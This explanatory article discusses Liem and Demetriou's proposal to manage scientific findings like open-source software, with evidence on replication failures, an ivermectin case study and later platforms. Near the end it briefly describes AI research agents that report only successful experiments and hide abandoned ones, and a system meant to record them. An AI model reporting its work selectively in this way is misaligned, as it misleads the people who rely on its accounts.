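# Cynthia Liem and Andrew Demetriou's proposal to treat scientific insights as open-source software

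## The problem before 2023: published findings that fail and are rarely corrected

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and improve. In 2023, Cynthia Liem and Andrew Demetriou, researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, proposed that scientists use the same approach to develop insights that affect society. They use "scientific insight" to mean what a field currently holds to be true on a question, usually drawn from many papers, and they consider only insights based on observation. Their position paper, *Treat societally impactful scientific insights as open-source software artifacts*, presents no data of its own. It draws on two decades of evidence from other researchers that published findings often fail when someone checks them.

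Liem studies whether data-driven decisions measure what they claim to measure. In the newspaper *Trouw*, she was the first technical expert to explain the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. She was also the independent director of an internal investigation into possible algorithmic discrimination at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency (PublicSpaces, *Cynthia Liem*, 2026). Demetriou works in the same research group, and both attend meetings of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, where researchers discuss how to reform the field.

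### Repeating published studies

Replicability means that repeating a study gives consistent results. Many researchers now use a separate word, reproducibility, for rerunning the same analysis on the same data. Liem and Demetriou deliberately don't distinguish between the two because they are concerned with both.

The best-known test of whether published findings hold up comes from psychology. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reports how the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. The group tested one key result from each article, usually from the last experiment. Before running each study, they asked the original researchers for materials and comments on the plan, then registered the plan publicly. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. Only 35 of those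 results were statistically significant in the same direction when repeated. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than one time in twenty. The new studies were large enough that about 89 should have succeeded if every original effect had been real and accurately measured. The average effect, expressed as a correlation (0 for no relationship, 1 for a perfect one), fell from 0.40 to 0.20. In social psychology 14 of 55 results were successfully repeated, compared with 21 of 42 in cognitive psychology.

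The success rate reported in cancer biology was lower and is harder to judge. In *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research*, Begley and Ellis (2012) reported that scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to confirm 53 "landmark" papers before building drug programmes on them, and succeeded with six. Some failures were likely because the scientists had chosen papers that described something completely new. When a finding failed, they contacted the original authors, exchanged reagents and sometimes repeated the experiment in the original laboratory. Amgen released no details of the studies or methods, so outsiders cannot check any of this, and the Open Science Collaboration called the numbers difficult to interpret for that reason. Perhaps more important than the rate, Begley and Ellis observed that other scientists had written hundreds of papers extending some of the unconfirmed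 findings without testing the findings themselves, and that doctors had enrolled patients in trials based on them.

The Many Labs projects ran the same studies in many places at once, which helped test whether replications fail because the participants differ from those in the original studies, as defenders of the originals often argue. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff, Vianello and colleagues, 2014) repeated 13 effects in 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. Scientific American's *Dozens of Labs Respond to Call to Bolster Reliability of Psychology Research* reported that the tests fit into a single questionnaire of about 15 minutes. Ten effects replicated consistently, one showed weak support and two failed. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, Hasselman and colleagues, 2018) tested 28 findings on 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories, and 15 replicated. The Center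 for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated* reported that findings that failed tended to fail everywhere, with little variation between samples. This counts against differences between participants as the explanation, at least for these findings. Three more Many Labs projects published their results between 2016 and 2022. Liem and Demetriou cite the series mainly as a model of cooperation, since dozens of teams shared one protocol instead of competing for separate papers.

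A newer project is much larger in scope than these studies. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. Judged by whether the replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction, 49.3% of the papers replicated, as did 49.0% of those in psychology. The median effect size fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was inevitable because the team selected only positive results, some of which had reached significance partly by chance.

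The replication rate depends on how success is measured. Thirteen measures gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8% on the same project. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalyzed the data and found that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often provide too little information to judge whether the replication succeeded. Methods that pool the two and correct for bias in the original still detected some effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, so many of these effects may be smaller than reported rather than absent. Tyner and colleagues think the problem to fix is overconfidence. Exploratory research should produce dead ends, and the danger is that readers, especially policymakers, will take publication as proof.

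Papers from 2009 to 2018 cannot show whether later reforms have worked. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) provides a narrower check on recent work. It reports on 67 teams that reran the analyses in 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. Teams could fully reproduce 58.2% when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data, because the cleaning and exclusions that came before the final analysis were hard to reconstruct. Reproducing older papers also depended on what their authors shared. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports results from the same research programme that produced the 2026 replications. Analysts matched the published numbers precisely for 77% of papers that came with both data and code, and for 11% of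 those where they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Sharing may not explain the whole gap, because careful authors may be more willing to share.

### Machine learning has the problem too

Machine-learning experiments run on computers and can be very easy to repeat, so one might expect fewer surprises when they are repeated. In *Run, Forest, Run?*, Liem and Panichella (2020) looked at three tasks in which software engineers use machine learning: predicting which parts of a program contain defects, predicting whether a program's tests would catch deliberately planted faults, and detecting "code smells", signs of poor design that make a program hard to maintain.

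Liem and Panichella first surveyed 45 papers. Researchers in this area usually split their data randomly into training and test sets, and a lucky split can make a method look better than it is. Only 22 of the papers repeated the split. Only four reran their models with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and 29 did not report the settings used. None adequately addressed all the sources of variation that Liem and Panichella considered.

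Then they measured how much this mattered, on 26 public datasets with eight standard classifiers (programs that sort items into two classes, such as defective and sound). They used ten-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the data at random into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and rotating until each part has served as the test. They did this 100 times for each pairing of dataset and classifier, changing only the random division. Their main score was the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen defective item above a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In some defect prediction cases, the best and worst runs differed by more than 0.4, so the same classifier could look nearly useless in one run and excellent in another.

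The number is an extreme case, since it compares the best of 100 runs with the worst, and the dataset with the widest gap was unusual. It came from the text editor jEdit, where only 11 of 492 classes (units of code) were defective. When 11 defective classes are divided at random among ten parts, about three parts on average get none, so the classifier has nothing to find there. Scores varied less on larger datasets, and changing the seed moved them less than changing the split did.

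Another finding, which may be more widely relevant, is that three common software libraries gave different results for nominally the same method, partly because their default settings differed. One method classifies an item by its nearest neighbours in the data, and the default number of neighbours was 1 in one library, 5 in another and 7 in the third. Readers therefore need to know the library and settings, as well as the method, to know what the researchers did.

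Repeating the split does not fix a second fault, data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model during training. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, five from each of 200 patients, and wants a model that detects pneumonia. If researchers divide the images at random, most patients will have images in both the training and test sets. The model can then score well by matching a patient's ribs to a diagnosis from the training set, and it will do much worse on new patients. Rerunning the code gives the same inflated score, so reproducing the result does not reveal the error.

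The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have kept a count of such cases. Their first compilation, in about 2021, covered hundreds of papers in 17 disciplines. Their *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* (2024) put the count at about 650 papers in 30 disciplines. They consider this a vast underestimate. It is also not an error rate, since most of the affected fields are medical, which they suspect is because medical researchers check each other's work more. They first became interested in the problem through a line of political science research that claimed to predict the outbreak of civil war with an AUC well over 0.9, a result caused by leakage.

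### Why errors stay in the literature

Scientists have long had an official answer to error, which is scrutiny by other scientists. In 1942 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described four norms that he thought made up the ethos of modern science:

- Universalism: scientists accept or reject a claim without regard to who makes it.
- "Communism", in Merton's word: findings belong to everyone, so scientists must communicate them and not keep them secret.
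- Disinterestedness: scientists do not let self-interest steer their work.
- Organized skepticism: scientists withhold judgment until they have examined a claim by agreed criteria.

Many scientists still subscribe to these norms, but their funding, jobs and promotion depend on publications. Begley and Ellis describe editors and reviewers who look for a simple, complete, "perfect" story, which tempts authors to leave out results that don't fit. Someone who spends a year checking another team's finding may get little reward, since reviewers can dismiss the work as unoriginal.

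Liem and Demetriou write that scientists' correction of their own work is, in practice, "painfully slow and reluctant". They point out that an author who admits a mistake risks a retraction, a damaged citation record, and harm to their reputation even when the mistake was honest. There is also no ordinary way to repair a paper once it is published. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a finding that, of the articles that cite a paper after it has failed to replicate, only 3% also cite the failed replication. They have also heard from researchers who could not publish sound models because those models scored below flawed ones that nobody had corrected.

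### How an open-source project repairs a bug

Programmers also make mistakes constantly, and they have built routines for fixing them in public. For example, a few volunteers might maintain a small open-source library (a package of ready-made functions) for computing averages from tables. They would keep the code in a repository, a project folder under version control. Version control software, usually Git, records who changed what and when, and can restore any earlier state. The agreed working version is the main branch. Anyone who wants to try something risky can do it on another branch, a parallel line of work that leaves the main one unchanged.

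A hospital analyst enters two ages, 40 and 50, and leaves a third cell blank. The library returns an average of 30 instead of 45 because it counts the blank as zero. The analyst opens an issue, a public report of a problem. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what enters the main branch, repeats the calculation and confirms the bug.

A student who knows neither of them decides to fix it. She makes a fork, a separate copy that develops independently but keeps a link to the original. The library consists of modules, small parts with one job each, so she can repair the averaging function without understanding the rest. She saves her change as a commit, an entry in the project's history with her name and a short explanation. She also writes a test, a few lines of code that check that the function returns 45 when given 40, 50 and a blank. Testers call the source of the correct output a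 test oracle. Here the correct output comes from simple arithmetic, but for plenty of software nobody knows it in advance.

The student now sends a pull request, a proposed change that others review before a maintainer merges it into the main branch. The project's existing tests run automatically and pass. A reviewer notices that a column containing only blanks now crashes the program. The student fixes this, and the maintainer merges the change. A week later the maintainers publish version 2.3.2 as a versioned release, a frozen, numbered state of the project that others can cite while work continues. In the release notes they describe the bug and thank the analyst and the student, and nobody's reputation has suffered. Version 2.3.1 stays available, so anyone can check which old results the bug spoiled.

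The maintainers know that the averaging function is clumsy and still needs refactoring, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. Repairs they put off accumulate as technical debt. The hospital's reporting system uses the library as a dependency, meaning outside software that it relies on. Its developers may have packed the system into a container, which preserves the exact version of everything the program needs. This makes old results easy to regenerate, but it also preserves the bug. The developers may also find that another dependency doesn't work with version 2.3.2, a problem programmers call dependency hell. The hospital's average will stay at 30 until they fix this and update.

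## The 2023 argument: what science would borrow from open-source software

Liem and Demetriou want scientists to repair their findings using routines like those of open-source software. They argue that a scientific insight already resembles software because many people build it, it is never finished, and someone has to keep checking its quality. Researchers nevertheless publish it as a series of finished papers.

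Liem and Demetriou addressed this argument to software engineers. Their paper appeared in the Software Engineering in Society track of ICSE 2023, the International Conference on Software Engineering, and they had seven minutes to present it in a "Vision and Emerging Results" slot. They thought acceptance at large competitive venues had come to depend more on noise than on merit, and they asked in their slides whether researchers should "declare bankruptcy" on papers at those venues.

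Until then, software engineers interested in open science had mostly worked on their own field, by sharing their papers, data and tools. Liem and Demetriou asked them to help reform other sciences too, by joining existing reform movements, making the many separate open-science tools work together, and considering which of their skills other scientists should learn. The seven-page paper leaves most of the design to these engineers, since neither author is a software engineering researcher.

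### Why policy raises the stakes

Most of the argument would apply to any research, but Liem and Demetriou single out insights that affect society because governments have to act on problems like climate change and public health while scientists are still revising their findings. A hasty conclusion in these areas can endanger people.

The revisions can also make people trust scientists less. Someone who reads that a treatment works, and a few months later that it doesn't, may decide that the researchers don't know what they're doing. Companies and campaigners who dislike a finding can exploit this distrust, and Liem and Demetriou mention organised efforts to discredit research on tobacco, health, climate change and AI.

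Their remedy is more openness. Liem and Demetriou write only that showing people how researchers reached an insight "may help" them trust it, and they cite no evidence that it does. Near the end they ask, but don't answer, how scientists can allow public scrutiny without increasing public distrust. This question is hard for their proposal because a newspaper reader might see a long list of mistakes where programmers would see bug fixes and good upkeep.

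### Credit and a visible history

A scientific paper normally carries a list of names, in an order whose meaning varies between fields. Some journals now ask for contributorship, which is a description of what each person did, and many use a standard set of roles called CRediT. Liem and Demetriou end their own paper with a contributorship statement, which credits both of them with conceiving the paper and writing the draft, and Liem alone with methodology and supervision. A Git history would also show which of them wrote each paragraph and what it replaced. But it might not show who thought of a change, which matters in science, because someone else may have typed it.

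Researchers would pursue risky ideas on branches and send a pull request when the work seemed ready. Reviewers would apply stricter checks to work entering the main branch than to work on an experimental branch. Outsiders could open issues or propose changes and get visible credit, and anyone could fork the work to take it in a new direction.

The history would also preserve abandoned work. Psychologists have worried since the 1970s about the "file drawer" problem, in which researchers leave studies without significant results unpublished, so the published ones make an effect look stronger than it is. If 20 teams test a drug that does nothing, on average one will get a significant result by chance, and if only that team publishes, the drug appears to work. In a repository, the other 19 attempts would stay visible. This only helps if the teams open their repositories before they know their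 results, because a team that starts one afterwards can leave out whatever it likes.

### Small units for the right reviewer

Research on social problems often crosses disciplines, and a reviewer from one discipline may be able to judge only part of it. Reviewers also usually don't see a study until it is finished. Some journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, but the reviewers still have to assess the whole experimental design at once.

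Programmers review small changes, each with one purpose. Liem and Demetriou would divide scientific work the same way. A statistician could then check a model, for example, and a physician could check how the researchers diagnosed patients. Smaller units would also be easier to reuse. They ask which sub-experiments and analyses scientists could separate or refactor, and they suggest that researchers could draw up their own list of "smells", as programmers have for code. They suspect that few scientists outside computer science learn to think this way, because universities teach these methods in advanced programming courses.

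A study can fail even when each of its parts is sound. The questionnaire may be reliable and the statistics correct, but the conclusion may be wrong because the questionnaire measures something other than what the researchers intended. Programmers have a similar problem, so they run integration tests to check whether the parts work together. Scientists would likewise need someone to review the whole study.

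### Releases, testing and repair

Liem and Demetriou propose treating a paper as a versioned release rather than the final word. They compare it to a minimum viable product, a first version that is good enough to use and that its makers expect to improve. Authors could put their computing environment in a container so that reviewers could rerun the analysis without first installing all the software it needs.

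They hope this would make mistakes less shameful. Programmers assume that even competent colleagues write bugs, and they look for them. In the talk, Liem and Demetriou described the goal as fixing bugs "without fearing your whole application gets retracted".

Science has its own technical debt, which Liem and Demetriou call intellectual debt. They suggest it may explain some of the questionable findings in the literature. They take the term from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who used it slightly differently, to describe answers that work although nobody knows why, such as a drug whose mechanism is unknown.

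The argument is weakest on testing. Liem and Demetriou admire how programmers encourage it, and they mention test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. But they never specify what a test of a scientific claim would be. For the claim that a drug prevents deaths, it could mean rerunning the analysis, searching the data for impossible values, repeating the trial, or leaving out each study in turn to see whether the result holds. These checks catch different errors, and while some take minutes, repeating the trial could cost millions of euros.

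### From one study to a whole field

Liem and Demetriou apply their comparison to single studies and to everything a field knows about a question. The comparison fits a single study easily. The repository holds the study's data, code and text, and its authors are the maintainers. Researchers could do most of this with tools they already have.

A field's insight is much harder to organise this way. The main branch would hold the current consensus, which would depend on findings from many papers. Any of those findings might change, and Liem and Demetriou expect scientists to face their own version of dependency hell. Their models are Wikipedia and the living review, a survey of the evidence that its authors keep updating after publication. They invite readers to imagine climate science as one large software-like project and ask who would review what, but they do not work out an answer. Organising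 a field's insight also matters more for the paper's title, because policymakers mostly rely on a field's consensus.

### An illustration: ivermectin and COVID-19

Liem and Demetriou cite ivermectin as a warning about hasty findings. They did not apply their proposal to it, so the application here is only an illustration.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several small trials suggested that ivermectin, a cheap drug against parasites, prevented deaths. Researchers combined the trials in meta-analyses, which produce a single estimate and give more weight to more precise trials. They expressed the estimate as a risk ratio, the risk of death with the drug divided by the risk without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.5 means half the risk.

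Andrew Hill, a researcher at the University of Liverpool, led one of these analyses. Paul Sax, who edited the journal that published it, recalls in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022) that Hill's first estimate was 0.17, an 83% reduction in deaths. With more trials included, the estimate had risen to 0.44, a 56% reduction, by publication on 6 July 2021. The HIV information service i-Base reported that this figure was based on 35 deaths among 1,064 patients given ivermectin and 93 among 1,063 others.

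Eight days later, the preprint server Research Square withdrew one of the most favourable trials, by Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt. The medical student Jack Lawrence and others had found serious irregularities in its data, and about 79 participants had records nearly identical to those of others. In *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, Hill, Garratt and colleagues (2021) removed this trial and a Lebanese one that also seemed to contain duplicate patients, and left eight trials with a high risk of bias out of their main analysis. The risk ratio rose to 0.90, which is not statistically significant.

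Bryant, Lawrie and Fordham (2021) made a smaller change and reached the opposite conclusion. In a letter about *Ivermectin for Prevention and Treatment of COVID-19 Infection*, they removed only the Egyptian trial from their meta-analysis and still found 49% fewer deaths. They declined to issue a correction while the accusations remained in dispute. All three belonged to a panel that had recommended ivermectin, although Bryant and Lawrie did not vote.

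| Meta-analysis | Trials the team left out after the accusations | Risk ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hill's team, July 2021 | None | 0.44 (0.25–0.77) |
| Hill's team, corrected | Egyptian and Lebanese trials, plus those with a high risk of bias | 0.90 (0.57–1.42) |
| Bryant's team, original | None | 0.38 (0.19–0.73) |
| Bryant's team, reanalysis | Egyptian trial only | 0.51 (0.27–0.95) |

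Later evidence supports Hill's correction. In *Ivermectin for COVID-19*, Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington (2022) compared trials by quality and found a risk ratio of 0.08 in the potentially fraudulent trial and 0.96 in trials with a low risk of bias. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 40 trials, found no significant effect on deaths.

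If both teams had run their meta-analyses as open-source projects, each would have listed the Egyptian trial as a dependency, and a warning could have appeared on both analyses the day Research Square withdrew the trial. Instead, Hill's journal posted an expression of concern almost four weeks later, and Retraction Watch noted in *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021) that Hill's article did not yet link to it. The journal that published Bryant's analysis did not issue a notice until early 2022.

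Lawrence could have opened an issue and attached the duplicate records. Both teams would have had to answer him there, where anyone could check.

Hill's team could then have published a new release and recorded each removal as a separate commit, with its own pooled result. Readers would have seen how much of the move from 0.44 to 0.90 came from removing the Egyptian trial and how much from the stricter standard for the others. The actual record is confusing. The corrected text sits at the old article's address and is marked as accepted on 5 July 2021, yet it discusses the withdrawal of the Egyptian trial in mid-July. Someone who follows an old citation to check the 0.44 finds an abstract that gives 0.90, in an article the journal has labelled "retracted".

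None of this would have exposed the bad data. Hill had asked the researchers behind the largest trial about their results, and they repeatedly assured him that the data were sound. He was pooling published summaries, and the duplicates were visible only in individual patients' records, so the trial was like a software dependency whose source code nobody could read. Lawrence and four colleagues therefore proposed in a letter to *Nature Medicine* that anyone pooling COVID-19 trials should request and review those records. The letter appears in Medical Brief's *Ivermectin papers show limitations of ‘inherently unreliable’ summary data*.

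Warnings would still help in many less famous cases. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, identified 1,330 retracted trials that had contributed to 4,095 meta-analyses. Removing the trials reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses and changed its statistical significance in 16%. Only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after such a retraction, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. The French research centre CRESS reports on 50 reviews in leading medical journals that included a retracted study. Of these, 74% were published before the retraction, so more careful checking before publication would not have caught the problem.

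### Claims with no known right answer

The student who fixed the averaging function knew that the answer was 45, but nobody had such a test oracle for ivermectin. Repeating the study may not supply one either, since a single replication is often inconclusive. Programmers call a test "flaky" if it passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code, and they tend to stop trusting such tests.

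Software engineers have also learned to test software whose correct output they don't know, by checking relations that must hold whatever the answer is. For example, shuffling the order of the patients should not change a pooled result, and two people who write the same analysis independently should get the same number. The Egyptian trial would have failed a check for near-identical patient records. Checks like these can show that evidence is unreliable, but a trial can pass all of them and still give the wrong answer about the drug.

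Liem and Demetriou write that many societal problems are "wicked", meaning that people disagree about how to frame them and can judge solutions only as better or worse, not as right or wrong. Whether closing schools slowed an epidemic is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer. But whether a government should have closed them also depends on how one weighs infections against lost education, which no test can settle. The comparison with software can still hold despite such problems if the main branch contains only the factual part. Separating that part from value judgments will be difficult when researchers disagree about which outcomes to measure.

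### The right to merge

Someone has to decide what enters the main branch, and when a project represents a field's consensus, that person also decides what the public will hear as the scientific view. Liem and Demetriou offer little on this problem beyond stricter review and the example of Wikipedia, and they note that the most urgent societal problems lack a central authority.

Journals are reluctant to take on the job. Peter Manu, who edited the journal that published Bryant's analysis, told Retraction Watch in *Ivermectin papers slapped with expressions of concern* (2022) that he had not retracted the analysis because investigations of the trials were incomplete, and that he had no idea when they would end. James Heathers, one of Lawrence's co-authors, said in the same article that journals often do not think it is their role to judge whether a paper is reliable.

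The best reply is that editors, guideline panels and systematic reviewers already have this power, because they constantly decide which studies count. In a repository they would have to record each decision with a reason, and a fork would show where two groups diverged. With such a record, readers could have seen that Hill's and Bryant's teams disagreed largely about which trials to trust.

That would be an improvement, but forks resolve disagreements better in software than in policy. Two hospitals can run different versions of a program indefinitely, whereas a health agency has to decide whether to recommend ivermectin.

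### Unpaid upkeep and hostile issues

A living review needs people to maintain it for years, and Liem and Demetriou concede that work on open science is expensive and "so far under-rewarded". In *Correction of scientific literature*, Besançon, Bik and colleagues (2022) report that they have received legal and physical threats for their volunteer work checking papers for errors. They want funders to pay for error-checking, employers to count it in hiring and promotion, and institutions to provide legal protection. They also want journals to publish successive versions of a paper with a record of the changes, which is close to what Liem and Demetriou propose.

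Software engineers have not solved upkeep either. The conference session where Liem and Demetriou spoke also included a talk about core developers who stop contributing to open-source projects. Automated warnings and smaller units would reduce the work, but someone would still have to read each warning and decide how to respond.

Maintainers would also have to deal with objections from outsiders, some of them valid. The Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine announced in *Ivermectin for COVID-19 review update* that a new version of a review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, had found no evidence of benefit in 11 trials. Hooper and Henderson (2026), a life science consultant and an economist, object that the review contained too little data to detect a benefit. Its estimate for deaths in hospital came from three trials with 230 patients, and Hooper and Henderson are right that so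 few patients cannot rule out a worthwhile benefit. A maintainer could accept the point and refer them to the 40-trial analysis. Without the trials at high risk of bias, its risk ratio for death is 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.18, which makes a large benefit unlikely but leaves room for a modest one.

Other critics would fork the work without waiting for a maintainer's answer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ivermectin for treatment of COVID-19* describes websites that publish their own pooled results, mostly without peer review or stated criteria for choosing trials. Nobody can prevent a fork like this, and to many readers it will look as scientific as the original.

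A company that profits from doubt could also flood a project with objections, since raising one takes minutes and answering it may take days. Open-source maintainers limit this by asking for steps that reproduce the bug and by closing duplicate reports. Scientists could similarly require objectors to point to a specific error in the data or analysis. This would filter out vague accusations, but a tobacco company could still hire good statisticians to write specific objections.

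## Attempts to put the idea into practice, 2022 to 2026

### Alexandria, the authors' own platform

Liem and Demetriou began putting their idea into practice before they published it. From April to June 2022, five computer science students at Delft spent ten weeks of a bachelor's course working on a prototype publishing platform called Alexandria. The students presented it at an interdisciplinary seminar on scientific progress. Liem and Demetriou thought the project was an excellent way to interest students in how research works.

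The prototype helped raise some money, which Demetriou used in 2023 to hire a designer, Zhuoting Wang. Wang studied what scientists needed from such a platform and designed several of its pages. In 2024, a new group of students in the same course built the first version in ten weeks.

Each post on Alexandria is a repository of Quarto files. Quarto is a plain-text format that lets authors mix prose with code in languages such as Python and R. The platform turns the files into a page, so readers can see both a chart and the code that drew it. Anyone may post research, ask a question or propose a change to someone else's post. Members with relevant expertise then approve or reject the change.

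The design covers two of the three parallels from the 2023 paper fairly well. Version control gives contributors a visible history, and reviewers can judge one small change at a time. The design covers the third parallel, releases and testing, much less. The site's description mentions no numbered releases that others could cite, no automatic tests, and no warning when a post relies on a finding that has changed.

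Alexandria also makes each post the property of the community, whereas a typical open-source project has maintainers who can refuse a change. Some researchers may not want to publish on those terms. The site doesn't explain how it would determine who has relevant expertise. Jack Lawrence, who was a medical student when he helped expose the Egyptian ivermectin trial, could have proposed a correction on Alexandria, but it is unclear whether he would have qualified to approve one.

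In March 2026 the site still described the platform as under development, and its section on the origin of the idea contained only placeholder text. The site gives no figures for users or posts, and there is no public evidence that scientists have adopted the platform.

### Platforms that offer some of the pieces

Scientists who want to publish in smaller parts or revise their papers already have other options. Leiden University's *Alternative Outputs and Platforms* compares eleven platforms, though not Alexandria. On Octopus, researchers publish eight kinds of work separately, including the research problem, the method and the results. They must link any results to a method. F1000Research lets authors post new versions of an article at any time and publishes the reviews, but it charges from $937 to $1,643. Lifecycle Journal is free, and researchers submit a research plan first and report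 the outcomes later.

These platforms still have practical gaps. Octopus accepts only Word documents, which are awkward for version control because ordinary Git cannot show line-by-line changes in them. Google Scholar did not yet index Octopus when Leiden made its comparison, so work published there was harder to find and cite. ResearchEquals, which also publishes research in small linked parts, does not support versions.

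A larger obstacle may be that researchers still organise their reading and careers around articles. The publisher PLOS spent 18 months on a project that included design research with about 650 researchers. Its chief executive, Alison Mudditt, reports in The Scholarly Kitchen that the researchers routinely ignored links to separate repositories, even when the data were well documented, and paid more attention to data and code presented alongside a familiar article. PLOS therefore plans to connect articles to material that stays in existing repositories. Alexandria's readable pages might help with this, but nobody has published a test of them.

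PLOS also concluded that publishers cannot fully validate data and code at scale. Mudditt proposes "checkability" as a more realistic standard, which means documenting work well enough that someone could examine it if necessary. This is weaker than the standard Liem and Demetriou admire in software, where tests run on every change.

### Earlier review, living reviews and paid error-hunting

Liem and Demetriou wanted reviewers to see research before it was finished. The closest existing practice is the registered report. They cite *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model* (2021), by Soderberg, Errington and colleagues, as evidence that registered reports improve quality. In that study, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports in psychology and neuroscience and 57 comparable ordinary papers. The registered reports scored higher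 on average on all 19 criteria. On a scale from −4 to 4, their advantage was about one point for the rigour of the methods and of the analysis, and close to zero for novelty.

This is encouraging, but the ratings measure what other researchers thought of the papers, not whether the findings were true. Authors also chose the format themselves, and more careful researchers may be more likely to choose it. The study supports reviewing plans early, but it doesn't test whether reviewing small pieces works better than reviewing a whole design.

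Liem and Demetriou give no comparable evidence for living reviews, their model for organising a whole field. In particular, they cite nothing on how often authors keep updating them. A living review that is no longer updated could mislead readers more than an ordinary review, because they would expect it to be current.

Paying people to find errors borrows more directly from software companies, many of which pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find faults. In February 2024 the psychologist Malte Elson and his colleagues launched a similar programme, ERROR, at the University of Bern. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that ERROR pays reviewers to check the code, statistics and citations of highly cited papers, mostly in psychology. The team planned 100 reviews over four years and posted the first in May 2024. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reported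 that reviewers who find nothing receive the minimum payment of $285. Reviewers earn more for more serious errors, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page.

ERROR also pays the papers' authors. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* explains that a check goes ahead only if they agree. They receive a bonus even when the reviewer finds minor errors, which might make mistakes less embarrassing, as Liem and Demetriou hoped. However, by the time of FAPESP's report, authors had already declined checks on two selected papers.

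The need for consent also makes it hard to estimate an error rate from the programme, because authors who doubt their own work have a good reason to refuse. In *The ERROR project* (2025), Elson's team expects most published research to contain at least some errors, but this was a starting assumption of the programme, not a result.

### Whether the workflow or the rewards are to blame

Samsonau (2026), in *Visible, Trackable, Forkable*, makes a case very close to the 2023 proposal but gives a different diagnosis. Samsonau argues that science lacks three properties of software development:

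- Visible: others can see the process of research, including abandoned approaches, as well as the finished product.
- Trackable: a record shows who made each change and decision.
- Forkable: anyone can fork the work from any point in its history.

For example, a group that disagrees with how a climate model treats clouds could fork the project, replace that one assumption and work out the consequences. Readers would see exactly where the two groups differ, which at present they would have to infer from two papers.

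Samsonau considers these missing properties, not bad incentives or failures of peer review, the root of science's problems. In Samsonau's view, there is no routine way to correct a published paper, so any error can be catastrophic for its author, and researchers respond by hiding errors and trying to look rigorous. Liem and Demetriou put more weight on culture and rewards. They blame the pressure to publish for much of the reluctance to correct mistakes, and ask software engineers to help change academic incentives as well as build tools.

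If Samsonau is right, a better workflow should change how researchers behave, whereas Liem and Demetriou's view implies that most researchers will ignore it until employers and funders reward them for using it. The PLOS research supports Liem and Demetriou. Mudditt found that early-career researchers wanted recognition for more than articles, yet many researchers still concentrated on articles because those advanced their careers. Samsonau also accepts that adoption will require new criteria for hiring, tenure and grants, which makes it hard to treat incentives as secondary.

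Samsonau replies to this kind of doubt by pointing out that many researchers once distrusted preprints, open data and open code, all of which are now common. But a preprint is still a paper that its author can list on a CV, while a correction to someone else's analysis usually isn't, so the practice of making such corrections may spread more slowly.

Samsonau argues less convincingly that reproducibility stops being a separate question once every step is on record, because anyone can follow the steps again. A complete record does let others rerun an analysis, though a rerun would not reveal data leakage. The Open Science Collaboration, which Samsonau cites as evidence of the crisis, repeated psychology studies with new participants. It could not have learned from even a perfect record of the original studies whether the effects would reappear.

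Laboratory scientists could object that they cannot record some of what they do, such as judging a gel image by eye. Samsonau replies that a workflow that captures 70% of the process would still be better than a paper that captures 5%. The numbers are illustrative, but the point is reasonable. A laboratory that writes down its decisions and failed protocols every week would reveal much more than most papers do.

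Samsonau does not cite Liem and Demetriou, and few researchers seem to have taken up their paper directly. Delft's research portal lists three citations and 68 downloads for it, although the downloads exclude people who read the preprint elsewhere. Liem and Demetriou also co-wrote one of the works that cite it, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024). The general idea has spread further than the paper, and in 2026 some of the most detailed work on it concerned research by AI agents.

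### XScientist: a research history for AI agents

An AI agent can run many experiments, abandon most of them and produce a polished manuscript that mentions only the successful ones. A person or another agent who takes over weeks later has little idea what the first agent tried. Luo's *XScientist* (2026) describes a Git-like record meant to solve this problem.

XScientist stores each hypothesis, experiment, observation, claim and review as a separate object. It identifies each object by a hash, a short code computed from the object's contents, so changing the contents changes the code. A correction creates a new object that points to the old one. Failed experiments stay in the history once the agent has recorded them. Links between objects show, for instance, that a result supports a claim, contradicts it or depends on another result. A successor can fork the work from any recorded experiment.

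These links identify which file contains a hypothesis and which contains the evidence for it, whereas Git only tracks changes to the files. They could also help with the dependency problem that Liem and Demetriou left open, because a reader could trace which claims depend on a finding that has changed.

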